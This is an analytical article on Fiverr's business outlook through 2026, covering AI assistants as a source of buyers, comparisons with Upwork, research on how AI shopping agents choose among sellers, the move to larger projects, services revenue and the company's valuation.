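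In July, Fiverr expected its investments in larger projects and better matching to take at least six more quarters to have their full financial effect. That would be around the end of 2027 at the earliest, some months after the period it had set in February for judging its plan. Fiverr is also developing the new technology on a smaller research and development budget. It spent $16.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, excluding share-based pay and one-off items, about 16% less than a year earlier.

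Fiverr could properly test Mira fairly easily if it expands access gradually. It could offer Mira to a random half of the buyers who begin describing a project and leave the rest with the existing tools. Once the projects finish, it could compare the value of completed orders per buyer in each group, including buyers who gave up. If Fiverr instead offers Mira mainly to customers with large projects, Mira's orders will keep looking larger than average even if Mira has no effect.

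## Whether AI assistants will send buyers or keep them

Mira can only help buyers who reach Fiverr, and Kaufman expects AI assistants to send more of them. According to Edgeman, Kaufman told investors that assistants bring fewer visitors than search, but that those visitors have a clearer idea of what they want. Fiverr charges its usual fees on their orders and treats assistants as a new way for buyers to reach it. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, GMV from first-time buyers who came through AI rose about 64%, while total marketplace revenue fell 12%.

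Upwork launched its own MCP server in August 2026. Agents can use it to search for freelancers or draft a job post, and freelancers can send proposals, messages and finished work from their own AI tools. Clients' spending on work that began this way grew by more than 150% from September to October. In November the company opened a public test of Upwork Now, which connects agents or clients with freelancers who are online and ready to start.

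The best reason to think that assistants could do more than replace lost search traffic is that agents could create jobs nobody posts today. A coding agent might need a person to check how a payment page looks on an old phone. Finding someone used to take longer than the check, so most people skipped the check or asked a colleague. If an agent can hire a stranger for ten minutes without any searching, the check may become worth paying for.

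### Growth from an unknown base

Neither Brown's remarks nor Edgeman's account of Fiverr's call gives the amount from which these percentages started, so they show little about how many orders the channel brings in. A channel growing 64% a quarter grows about sevenfold in a year (1.64⁴ ≈ 7.2), so one that started at 1% of orders would reach about 7% of the original total, while one that started at 0.1% would reach only about 0.7%.

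Fiverr's take rate implies that customers placed about $196 million in orders in the third quarter, about $70 million less than a year earlier. The table shows how long orders through AI would take to add $70 million a quarter from different starting points, if those orders kept growing at 64% and the rest of the marketplace held steady.

| Share of Fiverr's orders now | Orders through AI now, per quarter | Orders through AI a year later, per quarter | Time needed to add $70 million a quarter |
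|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.2 million | $1.4 million | About 3 years |
| 1% | $2 million | $14 million | Just under 2 years |
| 5% | $10 million | $71 million | Just over 1 year |

Growth that fast is hard to sustain for a year, let alone three. Fiverr's figure may also include a one-time jump, because the company probably launched its connections to Claude and ChatGPT between July and October.

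Some of these buyers would have found Fiverr anyway. Kaufman himself says people are moving from search engines to assistants, so a café owner who would once have found Fiverr through Google may now find it through ChatGPT. Fiverr would count that order as growth in its AI channel, even though it hadn't gained an extra customer.

Upwork's growth rate is for an MCP server that was about two months old. Upwork's clients spent $914 million in the third quarter, or roughly $305 million a month, so the server would need to start $3 million of work a month to reach even 1%. The 150% growth could be a rise from $100,000 to $250,000, which a single large contract could produce. Some of the work may also come from existing clients who used Claude to start jobs they would otherwise have posted on Upwork's site. Brown gave figures for other growing lines, including $112 million for freelancers with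 AI skills and an 8% share of spending for Business Plus, a paid plan for companies, but no amount for MCP. That amount is therefore probably small, though Upwork may just consider it too early to report.

Higher-quality visitors would make up for a drop in numbers only if they ordered far more often. In the earlier example, 50 visits from search led to two orders, an order rate of 4%. If assistants sent ten visitors in place of those 50, two of them, or 20%, would have to order to keep sales level. Kaufman's claim about quality may be right, but Edgeman reports no order rate for visitors from assistants.

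### What an assistant could take from a marketplace

An assistant can often do the job itself, and Fiverr then comes up only if the person asks for a human or isn't satisfied with the AI's version. If AI is replacing small gigs by handling the easy requests, the people who still go to Fiverr will tend to have harder and better-defined ones, which would also explain the quality of visitors that Kaufman describes.

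An assistant also makes it easy to compare marketplaces. Fiverr and Upwork are both available in Claude and ChatGPT, and an agent can query both in seconds, while few people would spend an hour comparing them for a $100 job. Fiverr keeps about 28% of the value of customers' orders, while Upwork's entire revenue is about 20% of what its clients spend. At those averages, a freelancer would have to charge about $139 on Fiverr or $126 on Upwork to take home $100. A buyer's agent would find this price difference every time, though most human buyers never noticed it. The comparison is rough, because fees vary by job and Upwork's revenue includes more than its cut of each contract.

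The companies behind the assistants may also want to be paid. Times of AI (2026) reports that OpenAI collected a fee on completed sales when it first let people buy goods inside ChatGPT, and Fiverr has already bought advertisements there. A percentage fee would suit small gigs better than advertising does. A hypothetical 5% fee would cost Fiverr $1.50 on a $30 order, compared with $25 to win the same buyer at $1 a click. On the $400 product video, it would take $20 of Fiverr's $113. Kaufman's statement that the economics are unchanged holds for now, but a company that depends on one or two assistants for new customers would have little power to refuse a higher fee later.

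Losing touch with the customer could cost Fiverr more than any fee. After buying the video, the owner of the coffee grinder business will need product photographs and perhaps a translated manual. If the owner asks ChatGPT again, the assistant already has the details of the product and can suggest any seller, on Fiverr or elsewhere. Fiverr would have to win the same customer again, and its marketing relies on repeat buyers.

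### How AI agents choose among sellers

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents shop for people. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The team tested it with Mexican restaurants and with contractors, who are more like freelancers, and ran each experiment five times. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or a multilingual crew. The customer's agent searched, exchanged messages with businesses, received proposals and paid for one.

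The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price.

A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and one that missed any was worth nothing, so an agent that bought the wrong thing lost the whole price. With an ordinary keyword search, the stronger models did better than simply picking the cheapest business that offered the right items. When given the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

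Longer lists made the agents' purchases worse. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at a setting that allowed little reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. A marketplace that can pick three suitable freelancers from a large catalogue would be useful to agents like these, which supports Fiverr's decision to invest in matching.

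The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. First proposals won 60–100% of the time and third proposals almost never, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed. The gap was smaller in some cases, such as with GPT-4.1 and contractors, where first proposals won 60% of the time and third proposals 13%. Taking the first of several equal offers does no harm, so the effect on buyers depends on how often a better one arrives later. This tendency matters more on Upwork, where freelancers answer job posts, than on Fiverr, where gigs already have prices and an agent can receive several at once. A translator who is asleep when a job post appears would lose to one whose AI software replies immediately.

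In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues used a mock online shop to measure more exactly what sways an agent. They showed agents eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or office lamps, and told them to buy one for a typical person. Across 500 trials in each of eight categories, they shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, so differences in the products themselves can't explain the results. The table shows how often each model would choose a product after a single change, if it had chosen that product 10% of the time before. The last row is calculated from the researchers' estimates of price effects.

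| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop labels it "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Its rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| The shop labels it "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Its price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

With every model, a rating a tenth of a star higher had more effect than a 10% discount. That should encourage Fiverr, which has years of ratings and can recommend freelancers itself. The effect of the "Sponsored" label is bad for Fiverr Ads, although a seller who pays for a better position may still benefit overall.

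Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of data, which is closer to what an MCP search returns, and telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Fiverr sets the order of its own search results, but if an assistant combines them with Upwork's, the assistant's developer controls which freelancer comes first.

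Allouah and colleagues found that the agents responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do in other research, but they didn't test people in the same shop. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) includes a human comparison, in which agents reacted to ratings and prices much more strongly than people did. In the most extreme cases, a higher rating raised the chance of a purchase by 81 percentage points with OpenAI's o4-mini, and a lower price raised it by 93 points with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Price counted for somewhat less when ratings also differed. A freelancer with a clearly better record may therefore be able to charge more, while two freelancers with similar ratings on different marketplaces would compete largely on price.

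Sellers can learn to exploit these habits. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, a second AI rewrote one product's description without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, and by more than 20 in the best cases, though three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested a tool that helps sellers find out why assistants pass over their products. In 100 trials, the tool correctly identified the signal missing from a listing 39 times, about 5.5 times as often as guessing would. Freelancers could use such tools to rewrite their gigs, but a new model may undo their work. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top and changed which products sold.

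*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates platforms and sellers that both exploit agents' biases. Its agents score a product by adding 0.15 times its quality, subtracting 0.30 times its price and adding the effects of bias. Position can add up to 1.30 to the score, while ordinary differences in quality and price change it by only about 0.15. Because these numbers come partly from Allouah and colleagues' experiment, the simulation can show what might happen if position outweighs everything else, but it adds no evidence that position does.

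Freelancers and clients may also end up with agents of unequal strength. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026) mentions an experiment by Anthropic in which people had AI agents trade for them and the stronger models consistently won. A client with an expensive assistant might negotiate a lower price with a freelancer who uses a free one.

None of these experiments involved Fiverr, and the two largest used models from 2025 that AI companies have since replaced. Newer models may compare offers more carefully. The experiments are less useful for predicting which freelancer an assistant would pick today than for showing that agents can have strong and changeable tendencies.

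### Buying inside ChatGPT

OpenAI tried to handle whole purchases and then largely withdrew. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from US sellers on Etsy, the crafts marketplace, without leaving ChatGPT. TechInformed reports that Shopify, whose software runs online shops, was due to follow. Fortune (2025) reported that sellers had to supply detailed product data in a form the model could read. In November Walmart joined with about 200,000 products.

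Walmart soon dropped OpenAI's checkout. According to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026), shoppers who could buy inside ChatGPT did so at about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's own site. Part of that gap may exist because shoppers who click through are probably keener to buy. Walmart now puts its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, where shoppers sign in to their Walmart accounts and pay through Walmart's system.

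On 24 March 2026 OpenAI conceded that Instant Checkout had lacked the flexibility it wanted, and said merchants could use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), published that day, presents the assistant as a place to work out what to buy. In a survey that month for Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* (2026), regular users of assistants in the United States, Britain and Canada said researching products was among their top two uses and completing a purchase was their least common. Few shops offered purchases inside an assistant at the time, so purchases would have been low even if many people had wanted to buy that way.

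Other sellers have mostly let agents search their catalogues while keeping control of the sale. PYMNTS's *Retailers Steer AI Traffic Back to Own Checkouts* (2026) reported in August that retailers wanted AI platforms to market their products but wanted to keep the transactions and customer data on their own sites. Shopify has gone further than most. In March it told merchants that it would make their products available in ChatGPT by default, according to Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026). By October outside agents could search its catalogue of more than a billion products and prepare an order, which the buyer had to approve, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026).

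Staying out of AI assistants is also risky. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* that ChatGPT has been drawing more of its product suggestions from sellers that supply it with data directly. If the same happens with services, a marketplace that doesn't share its catalogue with AI assistants would lose customers to one that does. Fiverr may therefore need its connections to Claude and ChatGPT even if they bring in little new business.

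The retreat from Instant Checkout favours the hopeful view that assistants will send buyers, because it suggests running a sale is harder than recommending a product. Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, reports that orders through AI on Shopify have grown 15-fold, but that tests by QAwerk found checkouts, product data and refunds unready for agents. Customers may hesitate too. Meta's new agent, Muse, reached first place in Apple's app ranking ten days after its launch, but PYMNTS, in *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026), expects that persuading people to give an agent their passwords, inbox and payment details will be harder.

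OpenAI hasn't given up its place between businesses and customers, though. In November 2026 it was testing a Business Hub, where verified firms manage their ChatGPT profiles, and separate Business Agents that answer customers' questions for eligible American online shops and service companies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). A design studio that now finds clients on Fiverr might one day find them through ChatGPT and bill them directly.

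### Whether an agent still needs a marketplace

A buyer's AI agent can find freelancers, compare them and write the brief. The marketplace still holds the money, settles disputes and keeps a record of each freelancer's work. Those who expect assistants to send buyers to Fiverr think buyers and freelancers who don't know each other will still need these services, while those who expect assistants to keep the buyers think others can provide them.

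Holding payments in escrow is the easiest part of Fiverr's service to copy. RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents to hire people, already does this. It also has an MCP server and lists more than 787,000 profiles. But a profile only means that someone signed up, and many of the advertised tasks, such as inspecting a storefront or collecting a package, must be done in person. RentAHuman is not yet evidence that agents will buy the kind of work Fiverr sells from a newcomer.

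Disputes are less attractive for AI companies to take on. Somebody has to judge whether a dull video met the brief, whereas a shop owes a refund for a grinder that arrives broken. That judgment is harder if an agent wrote the brief and left out something its user wanted. OpenAI left payment to merchants even for ordinary goods, so it seems unlikely to take on disputes over freelance work soon.

Fiverr's strongest asset is its record of freelancers' past work. The experiments suggest that agents rely heavily on ratings, which a new marketplace doesn't have. But Fiverr publishes its reviews, so an assistant could in principle read them and send the buyer to the freelancer's own website. Fiverr's records of cancelled orders and returning clients are better protected because only Fiverr's matching system can use them.

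A good record also matters most for the first order. Once the grinder's owner has bought three good videos from the same person, they no longer need reviews to trust each other. Many such pairs stay on a marketplace because it handles the agreement, the files and the payment, but an AI agent could soon do most of that paperwork. Leaving becomes more tempting as jobs get bigger, because Fiverr's share is about $8 on a $30 edit, which is hardly worth the trouble of avoiding, but nearly $850 on a $3,000 website, where a buyer has most reason to want protection.

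## Whether larger projects and other services can replace small gigs

At its average take rate, Fiverr earns about as much from one $3,000 website as from a hundred $30 edits, so larger projects could replace lost small gigs whether search or AI caused the loss. This works only if enough businesses want large projects and AI doesn't become able to do those too. Fiverr's other source of growth is services revenue, some of which doesn't depend on freelance orders.

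### The argument for moving upmarket

On the July call, Kaufman said that as models improve, the gap widens between what AI can do and what an ordinary business manages to do with it. He expects businesses to pay freelancers to close that gap and take responsibility for the result. He also told investors that customers want AI built in throughout their operations, rather than just a single customer-support agent.

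One of Kaufman's examples was a growing distributor that hired a team of freelancers with different skills to build its wholesale inventory and logistics software. The distributor now runs its daily supply chain on the software, which also prepares for a second phase, a checkout system for retail shops. A job like this is hard to hand to an AI assistant because much of the work is finding out how a particular warehouse operates. The example shows the kind of work Fiverr wants, but Kaufman didn't give the price, so it's unclear how much Fiverr earns from it.

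AI could also increase the number of larger projects by making them cheaper. A distributor that couldn't afford $50,000 for its own software might pay a freelancer $10,000 if AI writes most of the code. But customers who would have paid the full price would also pay less, and Fiverr takes a percentage of what they pay. If a typical project fell from $10,000 to $4,000, Fiverr would need two and a half times as many projects to earn the same amount.

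On that call, Nat Schindler of Scotiabank raised the main objection by asking Kaufman how Fiverr could be confident that further jumps in AI wouldn't overtake even adaptable freelancers during the six-quarter transition. Fiverr had long argued that AI was little threat to it because freelancers adapt quickly and a marketplace can sell whatever they learn to do. Kaufman stood by that argument but said that AI removes demand for some skills faster than businesses work out which new ones they need. He compared AI to websites, which many businesses thought optional 30 years ago.

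That is a reasonable explanation of why losses would come before gains, but a less convincing reason to think freelancers will keep the new work. Many small businesses that once paid someone to build a website now make their own with cheap tools, and they could start handling their own AI integration even sooner. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about nine months, half the length of Fiverr's planned transition.

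Schindler also asked whether Fiverr was turning into a staffing company, since a large project is hard to fit into a single listing. Kaufman replied that Fiverr would keep selling finished results, but would also help clients define what they need and take a larger part in getting it done. This would keep some of the simplicity of a gig, but it is more work for Fiverr than listing a $30 edit. Mira could do some of that work cheaply. If people have to do the rest, large projects will be less profitable than they appear from their fees.

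### What large projects bring in now

Projects worth $1,000 or more made up 16% of the value of completed orders in the twelve months to September 2026, up from 15% in June. Because total orders were shrinking, the value of these projects barely changed, at about $146 million.

Edgeman reports mid-teens growth for programming and graphics, the fastest of any category, so large projects as a whole probably grew more slowly.

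Stefanos Crist of Needham asked in July how large the share would have to become to offset the decline in small jobs. Levy-Dadon didn't give a figure, but said the average buyer spent only $368 a year, which left plenty of room to grow towards $1,000. In his opening remarks, Kaufman described the projects between those two amounts as an opportunity in themselves.

Larger projects have room to grow, but most buyers may never have a $1,000 project. Buyers spend $146 million a year on projects of $1,000 or more, which means at most 146,000 projects, completed by at most 6% of Fiverr's 2.45 million active buyers. Better matching doesn't turn a café owner who needs a menu translated into a customer for inventory software. The range below $1,000 isn't growing yet either, as most project sizes there had lost at least a tenth of their orders by June.

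### How fast they would have to grow

If large projects are a small share of the work ordered on Fiverr, they have to grow much faster than small ones shrink to keep the total steady. Suppose customers order $100 of work a year, $16 of it in large projects and $84 in small ones. If large projects grow by 15% over the next year, to $18.40, and small ones shrink by 20%, to $67.20, the total falls by about 14%, to $85.60. Large projects would have to grow by 105% to make up for the $16.80 lost on small ones.

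The balance improves each year as the growing part becomes larger. The total stops falling once large projects reach a certain share of orders:

break-even share = decline rate of small jobs ÷ (growth rate of large projects + decline rate of small jobs).

With 15% growth and a 20% decline, that is 20 ÷ 35, or 57%. The table shows the result for other rates, including the 25% and 34% that Fiverr reported in July for its two best categories. Each row assumes the rates hold every year.

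| Large projects grow by | Small jobs shrink by | Break-even share | Time to reach it from 16% | Lowest yearly total (now = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 57% | More than 5 years | 59 |
| 15% | 10% | 40% | About 5 years | 82 |
| 25% | 20% | 44% | About 3 years | 73 |
| 34% | 20% | 37% | About 2 years | 82 |

Only the last row comes close to Fiverr's timetable of at least six quarters. That scenario requires every kind of large project to grow as fast as programming did before the summer. Even then, the marketplace would lose almost a fifth of its orders before starting to recover.

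Even the first row may be too optimistic. Fiverr's take rates imply that customers ordered about 26% less in the third quarter than a year earlier. Unless large projects fell just as steeply, small jobs must have fallen by more than 26%. If small jobs fell by 30%, large projects would have to grow by almost 160% in a year to make up for the loss.

Small jobs may not keep disappearing at that rate. The orders AI can replace most easily go first, and the remaining customers may have reasons to prefer a person. If the decline slowed to 5% a year, 15% growth in large projects would offset it once they made up a quarter of orders, which would take about three years. The shift to larger projects therefore depends at least as much on small jobs levelling off as on large projects growing.

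### What Upwork has managed

Upwork is further along the same path, and its results give some idea of what Fiverr can hope for. Clients spent $914 million there in the third quarter of 2026. Businesses evidently pay people to help them with AI, since spending on freelancers with AI skills rose 55% to $112 million, about 75% of what Fiverr's customers spend on projects over $1,000 in a whole year.

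The $112 million, however, counts work done by freelancers who list AI skills, whatever the work was. If a programmer adds AI skills to a profile and keeps the same clients, the figure could rise without any new demand. Even if the whole increase came from new demand, it was about $40 million, or a little over 4% of what clients spent that quarter, and Upwork's revenue still fell by about 8%.

Upwork's average spending per client rose 8%, but that average, like Fiverr's, can rise when small clients leave. The number of contracts worth $100,000 or more grew 7%, which is better evidence because losing small clients can't increase it. Spending through Upwork's Business Plus plan more than doubled, though some of that growth is probably spending that existing customers moved from ordinary accounts. Upwork says 40% of the plan's active clients made their first Upwork purchase through it, so the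 other 60% were already customers.

Upwork is also going further into staffing than Fiverr says it wants to. In November it announced it was buying WorkMotion, which legally employs workers abroad for other companies. Including WorkMotion, Upwork expects spending on Lifted, its business for large companies, to grow more than 30% in 2026.

Upwork has grown in large contracts and AI work, which is encouraging for Fiverr because it suggests there is demand. But that growth hasn't yet made up for Upwork's losses elsewhere, even though its clients already spend more than $5,000 a year each. Fiverr's customers spend much less, and it has to win larger ones from Upwork, which earned $63.8 million of adjusted EBITDA in the quarter, more than four times as much as Fiverr did.

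### Services revenue and AutoDS

Fiverr's services revenue was $35.5 million in the third quarter, 39% of the total. This share has risen mostly because the marketplace is shrinking. Services revenue would have had to grow by more than 50% over the year to make up for the revenue the marketplace lost.

Services revenue once grew almost that fast. In the third quarter of 2025, it rose 39.6%, from $24.6 million to $34.3 million, according to figures on the trading platform Webull. Growth was still about 30% in the first quarter of 2026, judging by the half-year accounts in Fiverr's July release, but fell to 2% in the second. Quarterly services revenue peaked at $38.4 million in the first quarter of 2026.

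Fiverr Ads and Seller Plus offer little protection against a shrinking marketplace, because their sales fall when marketplace traffic falls. Marvin Fong of BTIG asked in July whether freelancers were cancelling Seller Plus or there were fewer freelancers, but Levy-Dadon didn't say.

AutoDS depends less on the marketplace, but its customers face problems too. Many are dropshippers, who sell goods that a supplier sends straight to the buyer. In July, Levy-Dadon blamed part of the slowdown on weaker demand from dropshipping and influencers' campaigns, and expected services revenue to be falling at a double-digit rate by the end of the year.

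The AutoDS campaign that began in late August helped keep services revenue growing in the third quarter, even though it affected little more than a month of that quarter. If services revenue had instead fallen by 10%, Fiverr's total revenue would have been about $86 million, within the range it had forecast in July rather than above it.

The fourth quarter should benefit more, since the campaign is due to run throughout it. Fiverr hasn't said what happens afterwards. Revenue from a partner's campaign can end when the partner stops paying for it or has reached most of the shop owners it wants. Kaufman also credited AutoDS's software and its AI tools that create shop content. Revenue from these could last longer if customers who arrive through the campaign keep subscribing, which Fiverr could show by reporting how many still pay six months later. The fall from $38.4 million to $34.6 million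 between the first two quarters of 2026 is a reason not to treat one good quarter as a trend.

### Profit, cash and the share price

In July, investors complained mainly about the length of the transition. CTech called six quarters unusually long for a public company and pointed out that the AI causing the disruption would keep improving in the meantime. Fiverr was worth around $415 million that morning, and its shares fell 20% before the market opened.

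Fiverr's shares jumped on the October results and then gave back part of the gain, so it is less accurate to say that they fell again. 24/7 Wall St. reported a 6.4% drop to $8.53 on 29 October, but measured it from that morning's opening price of $9.11. Ten minutes earlier, its list of the day's biggest gainers had Fiverr up 6.6% at $8.62, which implies a close of about $8.09 the day before. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fiverr Stock Drops 6.7% After Hours, Slipping to $8.37* (2026) reported another fall the next day, also measured from the opening price, but the shares were still above $8.09.

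At $8.37 a share, Fiverr was worth about $301 million, less than the $308.5 million in cash, bank deposits and securities it held at the end of June. Taken literally, that valuation means investors assigned no value to the marketplace or AutoDS. חביב ולדהורן also reported in October that the company was valued at less than its cash.

That makes the shares look cheaper than they are. Fiverr has no loans or bonds on its June balance sheet, but it has about $117 million in other liabilities, including unpaid bills, accrued expenses and services that customers had paid for but not yet received. That figure excludes the money it holds for users and owes back to them. Fiverr also has money coming in from others, so the $117 million isn't a straight deduction from its cash, but a buyer of the whole company couldn't keep the full $308.5 million.

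Fiverr has so far been adding to its cash, although a price this low suggests that investors expect it to use that cash up on a transition that fails. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and equipment, was $13.6 million in the second quarter, down 45.5% from a year earlier. Fiverr also made a net profit of $4.5 million, even after deducting $8.2 million of share-based pay, which adjusted EBITDA leaves out.

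Levy-Dadon gave adjusted EBITDA for the third quarter as $14.5 million, while Kaufman gave it as $14.9 million. Both figures beat Fiverr's forecast of $8–12 million. Adjusted EBITDA is adjusted gross profit (revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service) less adjusted operating expenses, which were $62.2 million. Levy-Dadon's figure therefore implies a gross margin of about 84.4%, and Kaufman's about 84.8%. The margin was 84.7% or 84.8% in each of the previous three quarters, which slightly favours Kaufman's figure, but it was 84.2% in the third quarter of 2025, so Levy-Dadon's is plausible too. Only Fiverr's full accounts can show which is correct.

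Cost cuts have limited the fall in profit, but adjusted operating expenses were only about 7% lower than a year earlier, while revenue was 15.8% lower. If expenses stayed at $62.2 million and the gross margin at about 84.5%, adjusted EBITDA would reach zero when quarterly revenue fell to roughly $74 million. That is 19% below the third-quarter figure, and revenue would reach it in a little over a year at the current rate of decline.

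Fiverr can cut spending further, but the easiest cuts would make its transition harder. Levy-Dadon said in July that Fiverr was protecting research and development because the transition depends on it. That leaves marketing, which Fiverr needs to win larger customers. 24/7 Wall St. reports that management has already warned that falling traffic will reduce margins in 2027 and has postponed its full forecast for that year until the fourth-quarter results.

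### AI as a reason for cuts

Many people suspect companies of blaming AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI washing". A company with weak sales can look modern instead of troubled if it attributes layoffs to AI making it more efficient, and investors may even reward it. Fiverr's shares surged in 2025 on the savings it promised from its restructuring, according to a headline on Webull.

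Fiverr had an ordinary reason to save money when it announced the "AI-first" layoffs that September. Marketplace revenue was slightly lower than a year earlier, and the number of buyers had fallen by more than a tenth. Levy-Dadon has since said that "internal AI efficiencies" help support Fiverr's margins, but not how much they save. What Kaufman said in July, ten months after the layoffs, doesn't support that claim. He argued that customers would need freelancers because even high-tech businesses were struggling to build AI agents into their work, and he gave Fiverr as an example. AI may have let a smaller staff do the same work in some teams, but Fiverr has published nothing that distinguishes this from ordinary cost-cutting.

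The suspicion is weaker for lost orders. Independent studies of freelance job posts found the same losses in writing and simple coding long before Fiverr blamed AI for its own. Fiverr does have a motive to blame AI for those as well, since nobody expects a chief executive to stop the progress of language models, but it is unflattering for a company to admit that software now does what it sells.
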